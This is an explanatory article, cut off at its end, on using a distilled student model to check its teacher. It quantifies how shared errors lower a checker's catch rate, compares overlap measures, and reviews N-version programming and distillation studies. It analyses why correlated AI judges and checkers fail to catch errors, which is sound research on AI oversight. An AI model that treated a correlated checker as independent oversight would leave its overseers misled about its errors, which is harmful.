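# Using a distilled model to check its teacher: how far the student inherits the teacher's errors

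## What distillation is and why distilled models are used as checkers

Knowledge distillation is a machine learning method for training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large, accurate and expensive to run, and the student is usually much smaller. Developers use distillation for both narrow classifiers and large language models because it gives them a model that has much of the teacher's skill but costs less to run.

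A distilled model is an obvious candidate for checking its teacher's work because it costs little to run. Someone who already pays for a large model on every query may not want to pay for a second one to check the answers. But a check helps only where the checker does not fail on the same cases as the model it checks, and a student may share its teacher's failures because it learned from the teacher.

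### How a student learns from its teacher

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A classifier gives a probability to every possible label, and they observed that the probabilities of the wrong labels carry information too. For a photograph of a BMW, a good classifier gives "garbage truck" only a tiny probability, but still many times what it gives "carrot". An ordinary training label records only that the picture shows a BMW. The teacher's probabilities over all the labels, called soft labels, also record what the picture resembles, so a student trained on them learns more from each example.

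A confident teacher's soft labels are barely soft, though. For one handwritten 2, the teacher may put a probability of one in a million on 3 and one in a billion on 7, and numbers that small hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by raising what they call the temperature. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each label $i$, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

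$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At a temperature $T$ of 1, this is the normal output. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly across the labels without changing their order. For example, with logits of 8, 2 and 0, the top label gets 99.7% at $T=1$ and the other two share the remaining 0.3%. At $T=4$, the three labels get about 74%, 16% and 10%. Teacher and student both use the raised temperature during training, and afterwards the student runs at $T=1$.

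Where the true labels are available, the student can learn from them as well. The standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,H(y, p_s) + \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_t^{(T)} \,\|\, p_s^{(T)}\right)$$

Here $H(y, p_s)$ is the cross-entropy to the true label $y$, which is large when the student gives that label a low probability. The KL divergence compares the teacher's softened probabilities $p_t^{(T)}$ with the student's, $p_s^{(T)}$, and is zero when they are equal. The factor $T^2$ only keeps a higher temperature from weakening the teacher's term relative to the true-label term. The weight $\alpha$ matters more here. The student trains only on the true labels at $\alpha=0$ and only on the teacher's probabilities at $\alpha=1$. When the teacher gets a training example wrong, its term moves the student towards the wrong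 answer, and only the true-label term moves it towards the right one. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with considerably less weight on the true labels than on the teacher's softened probabilities.

One of their experiments shows how much a student can learn from soft labels. They removed every 3 from the images used to train the student. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", which is a single number in the model, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. The procedure does not restrict this kind of transfer to things the teacher has right.

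With language models, it is often simpler to train the student on the teacher's text than on the probabilities the teacher gives each token (a word or a piece of a word). In the recipe from *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), by Kim and Rush, a trained teacher produces an output for every input in the training set, and the student is trained on those outputs as if they were the reference answers. In the best-known recent case, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 training samples. The basic recipe has no separate true labels, so if the teacher's text contains a mistake and nobody filters it out, the student is trained to reproduce it.

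Training on teacher-written text has another drawback, which Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares to a novice learning chess by watching a grandmaster. The novice sees excellent moves, but in positions that novices rarely reach. Similarly, a student that slips early in an answer ends up in a context that its training never covered, and its errors accumulate. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores each token by how likely the teacher finds it compared with the student. (Developers can measure the gap by forward KL, which weights it by the teacher's probabilities, or reverse KL, which weights it by the student's.) Part of the method's appeal is that it can take less computing time. According to Qwen team figures cited by Thinking Machines Lab, on-policy distillation brought a model to 74.4% on a set of competition mathematics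 problems, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with ten times the computing time.

These scores measure how probable each token is under the teacher, which is not quite the same as whether it is correct. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly, penalises the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the preceding tokens.

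The forms can also be combined. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that a student trained on its own text can still use soft labels. The choice of who writes the text is separate from the choice of what the student should match at each token.

### Blind spots and chance errors

Whether a second model can catch an error depends a good deal on the kind of error. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, define a blind spot as a coherent set of images, one that a person could describe by a common concept, on which a classifier does significantly worse than on the rest. A random handful of misclassified images is not a blind spot, because nothing unites the images. Their examples include skin-cancer classifiers that rely on the marks some dermatologists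 draw on the skin next to a lesion, so they perform differently on images with and without the marks. The idea also applies to text or any other input, and *ESCAPE* (2023) notes that "systematic error" is another name for it.

A proofreader makes both kinds of error. When she is tired, she misses a few typos, and no one could predict which ones. She also believes that "accomodate" is the correct spelling, so she misses it every time. A second proofreader will catch most of the unpredictable typos, because two people seldom lose concentration at the same line. He will also catch "accomodate", unless he learned to spell from her.

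### What a checker does, and why a student looks suited to it

A checker can be used in several ways. As a reviewer, it reads a finished answer and points out errors. As a judge, it gives the answer a score or verdict, which people use to rank or train models. As a voter, it answers the same question itself, and the majority answer among several models is chosen. It can also be the first stage of a cascade, where it reviews every case, settles those that seem easy, and passes the rest to a more expensive model or a person.

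All of these jobs involve high volume, so price matters. On OpenAI's price list, the large GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, while the small GPT-6 Luna costs 10 and 50 cents. The small model is a hundred times cheaper, whether or not OpenAI distilled it. Buyers often cannot tell how a small model relates to a large one. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), a cheap and fast model for high-volume work such as classification, describes it as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" but does not say how it was made from that model. Someone who uses the small model to check the large one may therefore not know how closely the two are related.

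Speed matters most when a judge is used inside a training loop, because it must score many attempts. *VeriFine* (2026) describes such a loop for models that reason about driving. It distills a large judge into a small one that returns all its scores in a single pass, about 300 times faster than the teacher on the hardware used in the paper.

A checker also has to be good at the task, however independent it is, and distillation is a cheap way to get one that is. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) needed a judge to decide whether a set of how-to instructions contains a flaw that would defeat its purpose. OpenAI's GPT-5 did this well, at about $15 for 7,000 examples. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 73,000 of GPT-5's judgements. On 200 human-labelled examples, the student matched the majority of annotators 80.5% of the time, against 83.0% for GPT-5, a loss small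 enough to be worth the saving for most purposes.

But the student learned this skill by imitating the teacher, and imitation can pass on bad habits as well as good ones. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately made several teachers end some of their lists one item early. They found that students which had almost never made this mistake could pick it up through distillation, though how often they did so depended heavily on the training method.

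Even a looser relationship than distillation, such as belonging to the same model family, seems to make models less independent as judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of language models to judge product data, the errors of two judges from the same family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a nine-model panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the items; if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one item in the whole test. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found a preference linked to the judge's own family in all four families it tested.

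The pattern is similar when models review work for errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and other work products. One review by the same model in a fresh session plus one by a different model found 56.7% of them, while two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come more from that model's ability than from its being different. These comparisons give reason to worry about a student that checks its own teacher, but none of them isolates the effect of distillation, and they don't show how large the problem is.

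### The control student, and the question to ask

If teacher and student both misread a smudged digit, distillation may not be the cause, since a small model trained without the teacher might also have misread it. Separating inherited errors from those caused by hard inputs requires a control student, which is the same small model trained in the same way on the same data, but without the teacher. Comparing the two students shows how many of the teacher's errors the distilled student misses that the control student would have caught.

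A missed error does the same harm to the person relying on the check, whatever its origin. The control matters because it shows whether training the checker differently would have helped. It can be hard to get, because many language tasks have no set of answers produced without the help of a larger model. Li and colleagues use the student from just before distillation as their baseline, which is a practical substitute.

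A distilled model's high accuracy doesn't show whether it shares its teacher's errors. In a test on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained alone made 146. The smaller one made 74 after it had also trained on the large network's soft labels. This is an impressive result for distillation, but the 74 errors might include all 67 of the teacher's, so that the student would never contradict the teacher's mistakes, or none of them, so that it would contradict every one.

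A more accurate model can be a worse checker. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, distilled six teachers into five kinds of student to identify sprays of particles that come from top quarks. They used the standard loss with $\alpha=0.7$ and $T=2$, and compared each student with a control trained on the true labels alone. Each of the 30 distilled students was a better classifier than its control but also repeated more of its teacher's false positives. Anyone who chose the checker by accuracy would therefore have picked the distilled student every time, even though it was more likely than the control to accept the teacher's false positives.

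An accuracy gain need not come from the teacher's knowledge. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) replaced the teacher's soft labels with equal probabilities for every label, which contain no information, as a further control. This control frequently produced the largest improvements, presumably because it discouraged overconfidence.

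Overall agreement between student and teacher looks closer to the mark, but most of it comes from cases that both get right. Chang and colleagues' judge shows how much it can hide. On the 200 examples with human labels, the student agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5%, or 181. GPT-5 departed from the human majority on 34 and the student on 39. Since there are only two possible verdicts, these figures fix the rest: the student corrected GPT-5 on 7 examples, overruled it wrongly on 12, and repeated 27 of its 34 errors. Used as a check on GPT-5's verdicts, it would have caught about one error in five. (Some of the 34 may be the annotators' errors, as each annotator matched the others only 85 to 89% of the time.)

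Even from the 27 repeated errors, we cannot tell how many the student inherited from its teacher, because there was no control student. The same small model, trained on human verdicts, might have made 25 of those errors, or 10. Mason-Williams and colleagues therefore split agreement into cases where the teacher is right and cases where it is wrong, and compare each with the same figure for their controls. The comparison on the teacher's wrong answers is the relevant one for a checker.

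## What shared errors cost a checker, and how to measure them

Suppose a teacher and a checker answer the same yes-or-no questions, each gets 10% of them wrong, and a person reviews every disagreement. If their errors are independent, the checker is right on 90% of the questions the teacher gets wrong, so it catches 90% of the teacher's errors. The more their errors overlap, the fewer it catches.

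### From error correlation to catch rate

Let $e_1$ be the teacher's error rate and $e_2$ the checker's. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on a share $e_1e_2$ of the questions, which is 1% here. Any excess over that product is the covariance of the errors. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, use the same split to analyse pairs of programs that fail on the same inputs. To get the error correlation $r$, divide the covariance by the standard deviations of the two models' errors, which are $\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)}$ and $\sqrt{e_2(1-e_2)}$ if a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0. Rearranging gives

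$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1e_2 + r\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same answer, so the models agree and the error escapes. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate follow:

$$\text{catch rate} = 1-\frac{P(\text{both wrong})}{e_1} \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{e_2-P(\text{both wrong})}{1-e_1}$$

The top of the false-alarm fraction is the share of questions that only the checker gets wrong.

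For two models that each err 10% of the time, the square root is 0.09. At $r=0$, both are wrong on 1% of the questions and the catch rate is 90%. At $r=0.3$, both are wrong on 3.7% and the catch rate is 63%. At $r=0.6$, which many people would call a moderate correlation, both are wrong on 6.4% and the catch rate is 36%, so the checker misses most of the teacher's errors.

The person who reads the disagreements may not notice that the checker is missing more errors. The models disagree on 18% of the questions at $r=0$ but on only 7.2% at $r=0.6$, and the false-alarm rate also falls, from 10% to 4%. Without the true answers, it is hard to tell whether disagreements fell because the checker catches fewer errors or because the teacher makes fewer.

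The same correlation can lower the catch rate much more when the teacher is very accurate. If the teacher errs on 1% of the questions and the checker on 10%, a correlation of 0.3 reduces the catch rate to about 0.5%. The teacher makes so few errors that the checker can also err on nearly all of those questions without raising $r$ above 0.3. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret without both error rates.

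### When there are more than two possible answers

On a question with many possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. An error escapes only if both give the same wrong answer. If $s$ is the same-wrong-answer rate, the catch rate becomes

$$\text{catch rate} = 1-\frac{s\,P(\text{both wrong})}{e_1}$$

When two models both get a four-option question wrong, and one picks at random among the wrong options, their answers will match a third of the time. For the earlier pair with 10% error each and $r=0.3$, that match rate ($s=1/3$) gives a catch rate of 88% instead of 63%. Real models match more often. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found an average match rate of 60% on one set of four-option questions, which would put the catch rate at 78%.

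Shared errors do not change the false-alarm rate, because a false alarm occurs when the checker is wrong and the teacher is right. When the two models give different wrong answers, the disagreement alerts the person, but replacing the teacher's answer with the checker's would not help.

A reviewer or judge doesn't benefit when a question has many possible answers, because its verdict is always either "right" or "wrong". The yes-or-no formulas apply directly if $e_2$ is the share of its verdicts that are wrong. "Both wrong" then means that the teacher made an error and the reviewer approved it.

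### Accuracy against independence

A less accurate checker can be more useful than a more accurate one if its errors are independent enough of the teacher's. For example, two models might be available to check a teacher that errs on 10% of yes-or-no questions. One is loosely related to the teacher and errs on 20%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.1 with the teacher's. The other is closely related and errs on only 8%, but with a correlation of 0.6.

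The teacher gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong. The loosely related model catches 68 of these errors, but it also flags 168 of the 900 correct answers, or 19%. The close relative catches 43 errors and flags 23 correct answers, or under 3%.

If a person correctly judges every flagged answer, the loosely related model catches 25 more errors than the closely related one but raises 145 more false alarms. It is the better choice if a missed error is more than about six times as bad as a needless review; otherwise, the closely related model is better.

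The person may also have time to review only 66 answers. That is enough to check everything the close relative flags, and she will find 43 errors. If she instead reviews 66 picked at random from the 236 answers that the loosely related model flags, she will find about 19.

Sometimes nobody reviews the flags, and the system adopts the checker's answer whenever the two models disagree. On yes-or-no questions, this makes the final answer always the checker's, so only the checker's accuracy matters. The loosely related model would raise the error rate from 10% to 20%, while the closely related one would lower it to 8%.

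### Four measures of overlap

Anyone who has the true answers can count the catch rate directly. Researchers who compare many pairs of models usually report each pair's similarity as a single number. Four such measures are common, and each leaves out something that a checker's user needs.

**Raw agreement** is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer. It can be measured without knowing the correct answers, but it rises with the models' accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two independent models agree by chance on at least 81% of questions if each is 90% accurate, and on at least 25% if each is 50% accurate.

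**The same-wrong-answer rate** ignores questions that either model gets right, which is why Kim and colleagues chose it. But it can be high even if the models are almost never wrong together, so it doesn't measure how many errors the checker misses. Its chance level also depends on the number of answer options. It is a third with four options, but was 0.127 on a test where most questions had ten.

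**Error consistency** corrects for accuracy. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare image classifiers with people. It starts from $c_{\text{obs}}$, the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ would reach

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Error consistency is the excess over that level, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

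$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

It is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the models err on exactly the same questions. When the two error rates are equal, it equals $r$. But it counts two different wrong answers as a match, so it overstates the danger on questions with many options.

**CAPA**, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, distinguishes between different wrong answers and also takes account of how confident the models are. Goel and colleagues keep the form of error consistency but redefine both of its parts. For a set $D$ of multiple-choice questions, where $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$, the observed agreement is

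$$c^p_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o}p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

This is how often the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The chance level uses $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and $k_x$, the number of options in question $x$:

$$c^p_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{1}{k_x-1}$$

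$$\kappa_p=\frac{c^p_{\text{obs}}-c^p_{\text{exp}}}{1-c^p_{\text{exp}}}$$

With this measure, they found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

The table shows all four measures for imaginary pairs of models that answer 300 four-option questions. Both models in a pair make the same number of errors. For CAPA, each model puts all its probability on the answer it gives.

| Pair | Errors per model | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Raw agreement | Same-wrong-answer rate | Error consistency | CAPA | Catch rate |
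|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, independent | 30 | 3 | 1 | 81% | 33% | 0 | 0 | 97% |
| Weak, independent | 90 | 27 | 9 | 52% | 33% | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Accurate, errors on the same questions | 30 | 18 | 6 | 88% | 33% | 0.56 | 0.36 | 80% |
| Accurate, same questions and same wrong answers | 30 | 18 | 18 | 92% | 100% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 40% |

Raw agreement is far higher for the accurate independent pair than for the weak one, although neither pair shares more errors than chance would produce. The same-wrong-answer rate is 33% for three pairs whose catch rates range from 80% to 97%. Error consistency is the same in the last two rows, although the catch rate halves from one to the next. CAPA differs between those two rows, but it is 0 for both independent pairs, whose catch rates differ because the models differ in accuracy.

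CAPA's use of probabilities can also mislead. Consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions, always giving its top answer a probability of 60%, and whose top answer is wrong on one question in five. Two identical copies of this model cannot catch each other's errors, because their top answers never differ. Yet their CAPA is only 0.03, because answers drawn at random from those probabilities would often disagree. If the check will compare top answers, it is safer to treat each one as having a probability of 1, which raises the copies' CAPA to 1. Goel and colleagues suggest this method for models whose probabilities are unavailable.

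CAPA's chance level also assumes that a mistaken model spreads its probability evenly over the wrong options. Test writers try to make some wrong options tempting, so two unrelated models that pick the same tempting option will score above 0, and their same-wrong-answer rate will also rise above chance.

### How many votes a group of models is worth

When several models vote, a common summary is the effective number of votes. For $n$ models with a mean error correlation of $r$ between pairs, it is

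$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

The formula comes from survey statistics, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* traces it to a 1965 book by Kish. Averaging $n$ independent errors divides their variance by $n$. If the errors are correlated, the variance of the average is $1+(n-1)r$ times as large, so the average is only as steady as an average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent errors.

At a correlation of $r=0.6$, two models count as 1.25 independent votes and five count as about 1.5. Adding more models can never raise the total above $1/r$, which is 1.7 votes here. *SynthAVE* measured a lower correlation of 0.36, at which a panel of 21 judges still counts as only about 2.6 votes.

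The formula describes an average, while most panels take a majority vote. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula is exact for the average of raw errors only if all the models' errors have the same variance, which for right-or-wrong errors means similar error rates. The formula also doesn't measure how accurate the votes are, so five independent coin tosses count as five votes.

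Two excellent judges both accept nearly every correct answer and reject nearly every wrong one, so their verdicts are highly correlated even if they share no errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which studies repeated verdicts from the same model, avoids this problem by computing the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers. When it pooled the two groups, two of the models appeared to have much more correlated verdicts than the rest, but the difference vanished when the groups were separated.

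### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Even two unrelated models may have a nonzero $r$. Software engineers once assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, all the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, a few fairly reliable programs make up one extremely reliable system. By the mid-1980s, engineers had put pairs of separately written programs into the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310 and into Swedish railway signalling.

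Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption directly. They asked students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran the resulting 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared every output with that of a reference program.

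Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas only about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Two inputs each caused eight programs to fail.

Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a shared university did not explain the overlap. The shared faults came from mistakes that people plausibly make on their own. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the task. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, at an angle of 0 or 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among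 the 231.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson had tested one small program and did not claim that voting was useless. Littlewood and colleagues report that the average group of three programs from this experiment, deciding by majority, was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. But some single programs were more reliable than some of the groups, so the average gain does not guarantee that a particular group will do better.

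*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. It used the original specification and varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed on the same input in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

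Majority voting helped here as well, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues also stress that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. But 27 of the 48 programs had no failures, so 10,296 of those 11,844 groups contain at least two flawless programs and could not have failed, which makes the figure weaker evidence for voting. The worst cases are more informative. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. Voting removed the failures peculiar to one program, but not those on a set of 419 inputs where many of the programs failed together.

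### Why unrelated models fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown mathematically why such overlap is to be expected. They imagined the whole population of programs that people might write for a task, and defined $\theta(x)$ as the share of them that would fail on input $x$. This share measures how hard the input is. If two programs come from this population independently, the chance that both fail on $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this is

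$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta^2]=(E[\theta])^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

If failures were independent, the rate of shared failure would be the square of the average difficulty. The actual rate is higher by the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose that three quarters of all questions are easy enough that no model gets them wrong, and that on the remaining quarter each model has a 40% chance of error, independently of the others. Each model is then wrong on 10% of all questions. But the teacher is wrong only on hard questions, where the checker also has a 40% chance of being wrong. The catch rate is therefore 60%, rather than the 90% that the checker's overall accuracy would suggest. The error correlation is 0.33, even though neither model has influenced the other.

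Extra models also help less when some inputs are harder than others. In one example from Eckhardt and Lee, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would be wrong on fewer than one input in a billion. With the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. On any input that more than half the population of programs gets wrong, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

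Their model treats all the programs as products of the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed for different processes, such as different programming languages or testing methods, each with its own difficulty function. For methods A and B, the chance of a joint failure is

$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

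A covariance, unlike a variance, can be zero or negative. In the example above, if the checker's method made a completely different quarter of the questions hard, the two models would never be wrong together and the catch rate would be 100%. If half of the teacher's hard questions were also hard for the checker, the catch rate would be 80%. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. They also warn that a very different method may be so much less reliable that pairing it with the better method leads to more joint failures than using the better method for both programs, which is the same trade-off between accuracy and independence.

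So making the checker differently helps only if the difference changes which inputs are hard for it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults behind coincident failures and concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to prevent them. Recent results on AI-written code fit this conclusion. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems, then simulated majority votes among five solutions. On average, voting achieved 44% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. This fell to 24% when all five solutions came from one model, but only to 42% when all five came from one style of prompt.

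Geirhos and colleagues found a more extreme contrast in image recognition when they compared sixteen neural networks, all trained on the same large set of photographs, with human observers. The networks' errors were more consistent with each other than people's errors were, even though the networks differed in design. But error consistency between networks and people was close to zero on line drawings and on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks and people found different images hard, so a person would have been a far more independent check on one of these networks than another network would.

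We should therefore expect even a control student to share some of the teacher's errors. Distillation adds a dependence that neither difficulty model includes. Both models assume that, for a given input, one program's failure does not make the other's more likely. This assumption may fail for a distilled student, because the teacher may have taught it the wrong answer for that kind of input.

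## How a teacher's errors enter the student

A student can learn a wrong answer directly from its training targets. When the training data also contain true labels, each target mixes the true label with the teacher's answer, and a short calculation shows which answer has the higher probability in the target.

### When the teacher outweighs the true label

At a temperature of 1, the standard distillation loss trains the student towards a single blended target. If $y$ puts all its probability on the true label and $p_t$ holds the teacher's probabilities, the target is

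$$(1-\alpha)\,y+\alpha\,p_t$$

Suppose that there are two classes and the teacher gives the wrong one a probability of $q$. The true label contributes nothing to that class, so the target gives it $\alpha q$. The target favours the wrong class when $\alpha q$ is more than half, which means

$$q>\frac{1}{2\alpha}$$

True labels correct the teacher's low-confidence errors more easily than its high-confidence ones. At $\alpha=0.7$, the target favours the wrong class only if the teacher gives that class more than about 71%. If the teacher gives it 60%, the target gives it only 42%, and the student still learns the right answer. If the teacher gives it 95%, the target gives it about 67%, and the student learns the error. At $\alpha=1$, the target is wrong whenever the teacher is. At $\alpha=0.5$, the threshold is 100%, so the target never favours the wrong class.

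With more than two classes, a wrong class outranks the true class if the teacher assigns it a probability that is higher by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 0.43 at $\alpha=0.7$.

At $\alpha=0.5$, a higher temperature weakens the protection that true labels give against the teacher's errors. If a student is exactly undecided between two classes, the true label pulls it toward the right class with strength $(1-\alpha)/2$, and a mistaken teacher pulls it toward the wrong one with strength $\alpha T(q_T-\tfrac12)$, where $q_T$ is the teacher's softened probability for the wrong class. With $\alpha=0.5$, the teacher's pull can't be the stronger one at $T=1$, but at $T=2$ it is stronger once $q_T$ passes 0.75, which corresponds to an unsoftened probability of 0.9. At $\alpha=0.7$, raising $T$ from 1 to 2 lowers the unsoftened threshold only from 0.71 to 0.70.

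These thresholds describe the pull of one example. A network fits many examples at once, so it may not match any particular target.

### Errors on inputs outside the labelled data

Kontonis, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2023) note in *SLaM* that a teacher's labels are almost always accurate when teacher and student train on the same labelled data. But the errors that matter to a checker occur on new inputs, and a student can inherit those even if every teacher label it trained on was correct, because it also learns how the teacher generalises.

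A skin-cancer classifier may rely on the marks dermatologists draw next to a lesion. It could classify every training image correctly and still give cancers a probability of 99% when there is a mark and only 70% when there is none. This difference appears in the soft labels but not in the true labels, and a student that reproduces it has learned to rely on the marks too. Both models may then miss a new cancer that has no mark. The same kind of transfer let Hinton's student recognise a 3 without having seen one in training. It may also explain why distilled jet taggers shared more false positives with their teachers than the control students did, even though the distilled taggers had true labels. A control student could also learn to rely on the marks without the teacher, so a shared shortcut does not prove inheritance.

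*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which the correct output depends on a factor that the teacher cannot represent, and the student learns only from the teacher. Hara and Hino prove that the gap between student and teacher does not depend on how much this factor matters, while the student's true error grows as the factor matters more. The first result is nearly true by construction, since the student's training does not use the correct output, but it means that a developer who watches only the distillation loss cannot detect such a blind spot.

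Wrong targets become common when the teacher labels new data. Developers often have a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled one, so they train the teacher on the first and use it to label the second. In an example from *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples* (Kontonis et al., 2022), an image classifier trained on a tenth of ImageNet labelled only 53% of test images correctly. A student that learned from such a teacher's labels would have no true labels to correct the teacher's errors. Kontonis and colleagues warn that students can overfit to these wrong labels, and show a case where removing them helped the student considerably.

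How much a teacher's errors harm the student depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 product reviews as positive or negative and gets 100 wrong. If the errors are random, about 90% of the labels are right for every kind of review, and a student that learns general patterns will mostly learn correct ones. If all 100 are sarcastic reviews that the teacher labeled by their literal meaning, the student learns to do the same.

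Language models' labelling errors seem to follow patterns. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compared wrong labels from Llama-3-70B with artificial random errors and found that the model's errors reflected real relationships between the classes. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025), a language model and the small classifier trained on its labels both did worse on rare classes. On one product-classification task, the small classifier reached 66% accuracy with labels from a 3-billion-parameter model and 96% with the reference labels. The classifier trained on reference labels is the control student, so the teacher's labels caused the extra errors. The accuracy figures don't show how many of these errors the teacher also made.

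### Training on the teacher's text

A student that trains on the teacher's text without true labels, and fits that text perfectly, makes each mistake as often as the teacher does.

A wrong answer in the training data need not do the student lasting damage. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) fine-tuned some students only on reasoning that led to a wrong final answer and others only on reasoning that led to a right one. The students trained on wrong answers remained competitive on mathematics benchmarks. This is probably because a wrong answer belongs to one problem, which the student may never see again, while the way to set out and work through a problem recurs in thousands of examples. But we can't tell from similar accuracy whether these students now fail on the same problems as the teacher.

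Not all of a distilled student's errors come from the text it learned from. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined a student trained on a teacher's reasoning about medical exam questions. The student's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, but its rate of reasoning errors also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher. The student had learned to produce more reasoning than it could get right. About 4 percentage points of the increase came from the 4.3% of the training text that the teacher had written with the correct answer in view.

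An error that the teacher repeats in the same situation should transfer much more easily than a one-off wrong answer. To test this, it helps to know the teacher's error rate in advance and to have a student that doesn't already make the error.

### Forward and reverse KL

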